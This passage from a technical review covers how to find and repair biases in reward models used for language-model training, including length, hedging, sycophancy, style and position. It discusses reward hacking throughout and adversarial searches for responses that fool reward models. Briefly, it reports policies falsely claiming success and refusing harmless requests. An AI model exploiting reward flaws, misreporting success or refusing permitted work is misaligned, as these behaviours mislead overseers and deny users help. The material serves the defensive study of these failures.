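The four newer models had the opposite bias and often scored a short wrong solution above a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. The edit helps with both biases because it removes the direction's influence, whether the reward head rewarded or penalised it. However, the improvement for the Skywork Llama model was not statistically significant.

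A length direction derived from mathematics may not suit other material. On RewardBench 2, the edit cut the DeBERTa model's correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07, but raised the Allen Institute model's from 0.37 to 0.44. Fein and colleagues interpret the rise as reversing an overcorrection. But that model tended to score longer responses higher even before the edit, and a correlation can't be used to tell how much of that tendency was justified by the quality of the responses. For a later test on open-ended prompts, they derived a new length direction from responses to similar prompts.

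### Hedging, stated confidence and answer order

For uncertainty, the matched answers differed only in whether they began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Adding this hedge to a correct answer made the reward models less likely to score it above a direct wrong answer, and lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across four question sets. After the edit, the average drop was close to zero.

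A good reward model should still prefer the direct version of an answer it can recognise as correct. The edited models mostly did, but less often than before. On GSM8K questions that the Skywork Llama model answered correctly, it preferred the direct version 100% of the time before the edit and 60% after. On questions it got wrong, the figure fell from 100% to 51%. The edit revealed a small difference between the two kinds of question, which the bias had hidden.

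How much of a direction to remove depends on the reward model. In another test, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers, then measured the correlation between the confidence level each reward model preferred and its own ability to answer the question. For the Skywork Qwen 8B model, the correlation was 0.18 before the edit, 0.33 with an α of 0.5 and 0.39 with an α of 1. For the Allen Institute model, it rose from 0.27 to 0.33 with an α of 0.5 but fell to 0.10 with an α of 1. With an α of 1.5, all five models had correlations below 0.06. A developer therefore needs held-out questions with known answers to choose α.

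All five reward models also favoured answers in certain positions, such as option A in a multiple-choice list. On GSM8K, the edit reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points for the DeBERTa model, from 10.8 to 7.9 for the Allen Institute model, and from 7.8 to 6.4 for Skywork Qwen 8B. The other two models showed no clear improvement.

### Side effects on other scores

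Removing these directions hardly changed general accuracy. The mean on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before editing and between 69.3% and 70.1% afterwards, even with several directions removed at once. Fein and colleagues also used a statistical test to show that any loss was smaller than 5 points. That margin is wide, since only about 5 points separated the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard, but the measured losses were much smaller.

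The edit can affect the size of the scores much more than their accuracy. In one Skywork model, removing the uncertainty direction cut the average gap between preferred and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2 points. This gives the drift penalty almost four times as much weight relative to the reward, so before training, a developer should rescale the edited scores or adjust the penalty.

In one test, each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions that a small Llama model had written for each GSM8K problem. Removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from the DeBERTa model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four changed by at most 0.2 points. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts, the edited model's choices beat the original's in a length-adjusted comparison for four of the five reward models. For the Allen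 Institute model, the original's choices did better.

### Biases that one direction doesn't capture

The edit did not reliably reduce sycophancy. The researchers selected questions that a reward model answered correctly, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement sometimes lowered this rate, but it also made the models favour users' correct suggestions less often. On one collection, the Skywork Qwen 8B model's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but its agreement with correct suggestions, on questions it had got wrong without a suggestion, fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. On GSM8K, the Allen Institute model's agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

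A test with linear classifiers helps explain the difference. For length, a classifier using the Allen Institute model's hidden states could tell long versions from short ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). After the researchers removed one direction, a new classifier reached only 0.509, so that direction had held nearly all the information about length. For sycophancy, classifiers that tried to tell agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.77 even before any edit. The reward models apparently represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way, so removing one also removes the other.

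Fein and colleagues also found that scores depend on which language model's style a response resembles. For each of ten language models, they measured how much more probability that model assigned to a response than the others did, and correlated this with the reward. Across 4,800 responses, the correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. Squaring these figures suggests that style accounts for about 1% of the variation in the ranking on average, and 4% to 16% in the stronger cases.

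The researchers suggest that this sensitivity could contribute to the lineage effect that Malik and colleagues found, but the evidence for this is weak. All five reward models, including those built on Llama and DeBERTa, had their highest positive correlation with the same language model, Qwen2.5 7B. The Allen Institute's Llama-based model had a correlation of 0.27 with Qwen2.5 7B but only 0.11 with Llama 3.1 8B. Responses that resemble Qwen2.5 7B's may also be better. Since the effect varies with the prompt and is mixed with content, the researchers don't expect a single linear edit to fix it.

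### Training policies on corrected rewards

Fein and colleagues trained no policy on their edited reward models, so their best-of-64 gains may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) did train policies. Their method also edits only the reward head, but it first learns edits for seven attributes, including length, formatting and sycophancy. For a new dataset, it then selects the edits that matter most, without knowing which responses people preferred. They trained two policies with GRPO on an ordinary reward model and on an edited version of it. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the results.

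| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Mean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3 4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3 4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
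| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Both policies became less verbose and less sycophantic with the edited model than with the original, and neither lost noticeable quality. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one reward model and one judge, and the table doesn't report variation between runs.

Suppressing one bias may make other qualities worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a Llama 3.2 3B policy with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from a Skywork model's reward, with four seeds per setting. As the penalty increased, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and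 TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. The penalty may have lowered accuracy partly in a direct way, by leaving the policy less room to work out an answer.

A simple model shows why a benchmark can miss this. Suppose the score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and all three are normally distributed in the starting policy's responses. Under ideal training with a drift penalty of strength β, removing length from the score changes the final average quality by

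−(covariance of length and quality) / β.

If β is 0.5 and this policy's longer answers tend to be better, giving a covariance of 0.5, the edit lowers average quality by 1. With a covariance of −0.5, it raises average quality by 1. The same formula applies to confidence, which rises if the policy's shorter answers tend to sound more confident. On a benchmark with a fixed set of responses, the edited reward model gets the same result whichever policy will be trained with it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only from such a benchmark can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true reward of every response is known.

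### Reconstructing a reward from a trained policy

Sometimes a developer has a policy that behaves badly but no access to the reward model that trained it. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) propose inferring the reward from how training changed the policy. For each prompt, they sample one response from the trained policy and four from the starting policy, then train a new network to score the trained policy's response highest. Ideally, this network scores responses as an implicit reward model would, though it is separate from the policy.

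The method then uses a sparse autoencoder to split the new network's score into contributions from individual features. It compares each feature's average contribution on known examples of exploitation with its usual contribution. If a feature usually adds 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4, but adds 1.5 points on these examples, it is 2.5 standard deviations above normal. The method flags features that add to the reward and are more than two standard deviations above normal.

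Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the original and reconstructed scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They also trained new policies on the reconstructed rewards, and GPT-4 rated the new policies' responses better than those of the original policies 46% to 49% of the time. The new policies were therefore nearly as good as the originals, but a faithful reconstruction also copies the original reward's flaws.

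To correct the flaws, the researchers trained the affected policies further in four ways. They rewarded only the unflagged features, subtracted a penalty for the flagged ones, capped the flagged features' contribution, or fine-tuned the policy on its own responses that relied little on those features. All four reduced exploitation. With the penalty, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

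These experiments repaired policies that had already learned to exploit a reward. The researchers didn't test whether the corrected reward works for training a new policy. The method also needs about 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour. Because it infers the reward from what a policy did, it is unlikely to find an error that no policy has exploited yet.

*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) proposes looking for such errors before a policy finds them. It suggests that some groups of neurons in a reward model specialise in rare inputs and learn from too few examples. A developer would find neurons that respond more to rare inputs than to common ones, use patching to confirm that they affect the score, and check how stable their outputs are. The developer would then retrain the reward model using additional data that activate the weakest groups, a penalty on unstable activations,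 or an ensemble.

Liu reports no experiments and states the paper's bound on errors for rare inputs without a proof. The existence of such groups in reward models is itself a hypothesis. Even if they exist, Nadaf's patching results suggest that identifying the components responsible for a score may be difficult.

### When to edit instead of retraining

Editing suits a reward model that works well apart from one cue, provided the developer can name the cue and vary it in matched pairs. It is especially useful when the original preference data are unavailable. A developer can repeat the classifier test in advance to check whether one direction captures the cue. If a new classifier can still detect the cue after the edit, the reward model stores it in more than one direction, as happened with length in the smallest Skywork model (AUC 0.77).

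The direction that best detects a feature may not be the best one to edit. Liu and colleagues removed the directions their autoencoder used to represent each attribute and got average gains of only 0.4 to 0.6 points on three bias benchmarks. When they instead used the direction in which hidden states varied together with the attribute, the gains were 6.0 to 15.7 points. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses several sparse features linked to style and reports an average gain of 7.3 points across six reward models on pairs where style and quality conflict.

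In the same comparison, combining several edits raised accuracy on the three benchmarks by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, while the better of two fine-tuning methods raised it by 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6. The 18.0-point gain may overstate the improvement, because that benchmark contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, and a reward model that always penalised length would score 100%. On one of the other benchmarks, fine-tuning beat the edits for two of the five reward models.

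Retraining is the better choice when a feature is only sometimes relevant, such as agreement with the user, because the reward model has to learn when the feature should count. A method proposed by He and colleagues creates training data by adding a misleading cue to rejected responses, then fine-tunes the reward model to keep preferring the better responses. Retraining can also overcorrect. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that too strong a debiasing term in the training loss removed the bias but sharply reduced accuracy on RewardBench.

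An edit can't make up for behaviour missing from the training data, so unfamiliar behaviour still calls for new labels. A trial edit can still help with diagnosis. If removing the length direction stops the reward model from favouring the new policy's bad responses, length was probably the cause, and the developer knows what the new training data should correct.

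## Testing whether a repair holds

A repaired reward model may score the failed policy's outputs correctly and still fail with the next policy, which will have thousands of training steps to find another error. The developer therefore has to test the repair with a new round of training runs. The result is much more convincing if the developer decides beforehand what will count as success.

### A plan fixed before the repair

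Suppose a developer concludes that a reward model fails because it favours padded answers. Before changing anything, the developer could write down this plan.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Suspected cause | The reward model adds points for length |
| Repair | Labelled ties between short answers and padded copies |
| Expected change | New policies pad less, and their quality rises by at least 5 points out of 100 |
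| Policies | Starting models that played no part in the diagnosis, trained on both the old and the repaired reward model |
| Judge | People, or a model that supplied no labels for the repair |
| Possible new faults | Lower accuracy, false confidence, needless refusals |

The plan includes predictions for both padding and quality because one can change without the other. If padding falls but quality doesn't rise, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete. If quality rises but padding stays the same, the improvement probably came from something other than fixing the suspected cause, such as the extra reward-model training.

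Testing on new starting models matters because developers usually build a repair from the failed policy's outputs, by labelling them or deriving an edit from them. The repaired reward model will probably score those outputs accurately even if it has learned nothing more general. The original starting model is still worth including, since the diagnosis is in doubt if the repair doesn't help there. A repair that helps only on that model is too narrow. Control runs on the true reward show how much each starting model could have learned.

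The judge has to look at responses throughout training. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), many production pipelines skip this outside evaluation or run it only on the final checkpoint.

### Benchmark gains and smaller biases

Papers that propose repairs often report better benchmark scores but no new training runs. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) removed several directions from the reward heads of eight reward models. The models' preference for sound answers over the kinds of flawed answer that the edit targeted rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points. However, the answer pairs used to find the directions came from the same benchmark as the pairs used to test the edit. GPT-5-mini wrote that benchmark's flawed answers, and the flaws in a new policy's answers may look different.

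An improved average can also hide a new fault. After the edit, the overall accuracy of one of the eight models, which has 3 billion parameters, rose from 53.0% to 56.6% on a separate benchmark. Its accuracy on chat rose from 31.8% to 64.3%, but its accuracy on mathematics fell from 36.2% to 28.9%. The edit would have made the reward model worse for a developer who planned to train a policy on mathematics.

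Even a close match to the true reward does not guarantee that training will succeed. Beigi and colleagues trained new policies on their reconstructed rewards because two reward functions can agree on average but differ in the regions that most influence a policy's updates. A smaller measured bias is also weak evidence that a repair holds, because the correction may cause a new fault, as Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty did.

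### Edits carried through to a new policy

Few studies of internal edits to reward models go on to train a new policy. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) intervenes on sparse features that make preferences unstable but leaves reinforcement learning to future work. Beigi and colleagues used their corrected reward only on policies that had already learned to exploit the original one.

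The BiasReducer training runs by Liu and colleagues are an exception. In each comparison, the runs with the original and edited reward heads had the same starting model, prompts, drift penalty and schedule. Liu and colleagues also tried both heads in best-of-N, which takes less compute, so their results show how well best-of-N predicts a training run. The table gives the change from the original head to the edited one.

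| Measure and policy | Best of 16 | Best of 64 | Best of 256 | New training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (1–10), Qwen3 4B | +0.13 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.24 |
| Quality (1–10), Llama 3.2 3B | +0.23 | +0.04 | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| Needlessly verbose answers, Qwen3 4B | −10 points | −9 points | −6 points | −16 points |
| Needlessly verbose answers, Llama 3.2 3B | −13 points | −15 points | −12 points | −15 points |

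Verbosity fell in every test, so this part of the repair carried over to training. Best-of-N was less useful for predicting quality. It suggested a larger gain for Llama than for Qwen, but only Qwen gained in training.

The quality differences may also be noise, because each training result compares only two runs on 100 prompts. With that many prompts, a verbosity rate near 65% has a standard error of about 5 points, not counting variation between runs.

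The trial also tested the repair under favourable conditions. Liu and colleagues edited five reward models and trained policies on the one whose accuracy had improved most on pairs from Arena, a collection of human preferences. It gained 36 points, compared with 7 to 19 for the others, and the training prompts also came from Arena. The judge checked for unsupported confidence too, but Liu and colleagues report no figures for it in the trained policies. Overconfidence might appear as a new fault, since Lamparth and colleagues' policies became more confident when a penalty made them write less.

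### How many runs a test needs

Reward models built in the same way differ from one another, and so do policies trained on the same reward model. Let σ(models) and σ(runs) be the standard deviations of these two kinds of variation. If a developer trains *n* policies on each of *m* reward models, the variance of the average result is

σ²(models)/m + σ²(runs)/(mn).

Training more policies on each reward model reduces only the variation between runs, while adding reward models reduces both that variation and the variation between reward models. The table uses invented standard deviations of 4 for reward models and 3 for runs.

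| Reward models | Policies on each | Total policies | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 1.84 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.58 |

Training one policy on each of ten reward models gives a more precise average than training ten policies on each of five, and it takes 10 policy runs instead of 50. With only five reward models, the standard error would not fall below 1.79 no matter how many policies were trained.

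Extra reward models often take less compute to train than extra policies. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports about 32 GPU-hours to train a reward model with 8 billion parameters and about 192 to train a policy. Each reward model should have its own seed and, if possible, its own sample of labels. Reward models trained on the same labels can share errors, as members of an ensemble do, and the formula doesn't account for shared errors.

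A before-and-after comparison should keep each repaired reward model paired with its original. Suppose a developer repairs ten reward models and trains five policies on each version, or 100 policies in total. If the repaired models had no connection to the originals, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 1.33, or 1.89. Pairing removes whatever the two versions have in common and leaves only the variation in how much the repair helps. If that has a standard deviation of 2, the variance of the difference is

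2²/10 + 2 × 3²/50 = 0.76,

which gives a standard error of 0.87.

The developer might decide in advance that the repair passes if the 95% interval for the gain in quality is entirely above 5 points and the interval for the change in accuracy is entirely above −4. Suppose quality then rises by 8 points, accuracy falls by 1, and the two measures are equally variable.

| Design | Gain in quality | Change in accuracy | Result |
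|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | 6 to 10 | −3 to +1 | Pass |
| Unpaired | 4 to 12 | −5 to +3 | Fail |

The average changes are the same in both designs, but the unpaired design is too imprecise to meet the rule. Its result would have passed a rule that required only no statistically significant loss of accuracy, because a noisy experiment can easily fail to detect a real loss.

New runs on the old reward model are necessary because its first result may have been partly bad luck. Suppose the developer trains one policy on each of ten reward models and repairs the one with the worst result. With the same standard deviations and normally distributed results, that result will be 7.7 points below the mean on average. About 2.8 of those points come from chance in the policy's training, so a second run should score about 2.8 points higher on average even without a repair.

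Measuring a repair's side effects may take more runs than measuring its main result. In Feng and colleagues' 20 runs with an unchanged reward, the standard deviation was about 19 percentage points for the rate of admitting failure and about 5 for the solve rate. With 20 runs before a repair and 20 after, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points for the admission rate and 1.5 for the solve rate, so a 10-point fall in the admission rate could be chance. In 19 runs with a larger model, false claims of success made up between 2% and 59% of failures, so a single run after a repair would give almost no evidence about this fault.

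### Searching for new failures

A test policy may never come across an error that a stronger one would exploit. Bukharin and colleagues therefore trained an adversarial policy to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and another reward model scores very low. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the other model's, a response earns

R₁ − λR₂,

provided that R₁ is above the starting policy's average for that prompt. Otherwise, the response earns less than any response that meets this condition. Both scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 after rescaling, and λ was between 8 and 12. With λ at 10, a response with scores of 1 and −2 earns 21, while one that both reward models score at 2 earns −18.

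The researchers then kept only responses on which the reward models' disagreement was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting policy's responses. They treated this much disagreement as a sign of poor quality, though disagreement is a reliable sign only in extreme cases. In an experiment with a gold reward model, disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold score on the adversarial policy's responses, but −0.05 on ordinary ones.

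Human annotators judged 50 pairs of responses for each attack on three leading reward models. They preferred the response that the reward model had scored lower in 100% of pairs for a Skywork model, 83% for a Nemotron model with 70 billion parameters, and 79% for one with 340 billion. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to text without punctuation. Training an ordinary policy well past its best point was a much weaker attack, succeeding only 18% to 24% of the time, because many of the policy's responses were still good.

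Automatic judges can miss such failures. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 405B judged the attack successful in only 24% of pairs, while human annotators did so in 83%. Part of the gap may come from a stricter rule for Llama, which had to prefer the same response in both orders of presentation. A developer should still have people check some of the responses an automatic judge accepts.

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial response with a better-than-average response from the starting policy and automatically labelled the adversarial one as worse. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and retrained the reward model from scratch. Then they attacked the new reward model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the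 adversarial responses were too similar to one another.

The researchers then trained new policies on the repaired reward models. With three seeds and a gold reward model as the judge, the best gold score improved only slightly, but the score declined much less afterwards. With human preference data and other models as judges, policies stayed better than their starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. RewardBench accuracy rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a developer relying on that benchmark would have seen little reason to prefer the repaired reward model.

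These runs meet much of the acceptance test, but not the requirement for a new starting model. The adversarial policy and the policies in the final test all began as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the results don't show whether the repair would hold for another model family. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, three times the 224 used for ordinary training. The process also misses poor responses that both reward models score highly.

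The attack's failure after two rounds shows only that this search had stopped finding errors. A fairer final test would use a search that supplied no training pairs, with a different second reward model and starting policy. The developer should also run a new search after each repair, because attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another.

### Predicting the next fault

A harder test of a diagnosis is to predict which quality will suffer before training a policy. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, propose an index for this. In their model, a policy divides a limited amount of effort among qualities such as accuracy and clarity. For a quality that people give the weight *w* and the reward model gives the weight *r*, the distortion index is

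D = λr/w + (1 − λ),

where λ, unrelated to the λ in the adversarial reward, is the share of the policy's behaviour that the reward drives. For a quality that the reward model doesn't measure, D is 1 − λ.

Suppose λ is 0.8 and people give friendliness, accuracy and citing sources a weight of 1 each. A reward model gives them weights of 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The indices are then 1.4, 0.6 and 0.2 respectively, so the policy should overdo friendliness and neglect citations even more than accuracy.

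The ranking of the indices is more reliable than their exact values. Wang and Huang state that a policy puts too much effort into any measured quality with an index above 1, but this doesn't follow when effort is limited. If two equally important qualities take up nearly all the effort and have indices of 2.6 and 1.8, the policy will move effort from the second to the first, even though both indices are above 1.

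The version of the index in Nadaf's software library depends on how well a set of evaluation probes covers each quality. Its scale is reversed, so a high value predicts neglect. Nadaf proposes leaving one quality out of the evaluation and then training a policy to test whether the index predicts the decline. Wang and Huang also leave empirical tests to future work, and nobody appears to have published a result since.

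Whoever calculates the index in this experiment shouldn't know which quality is missing, since that would give away the answer. With six candidate qualities, a random guess would be right one time in six for one reward model, but only one time in 216 for three separate reward models. The experiment would also need policies trained on reward models that do cover the quality, to check whether PPO lowers that quality anyway.

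A wrong prediction would also need careful interpretation, because a policy might maintain an unmeasured quality that depends on a measured one. Wang and Huang note that effort spent on one quality can improve another, as when better reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. The experimenter should choose qualities that can change separately, such as accuracy and politeness, and confirm this on existing responses before training.
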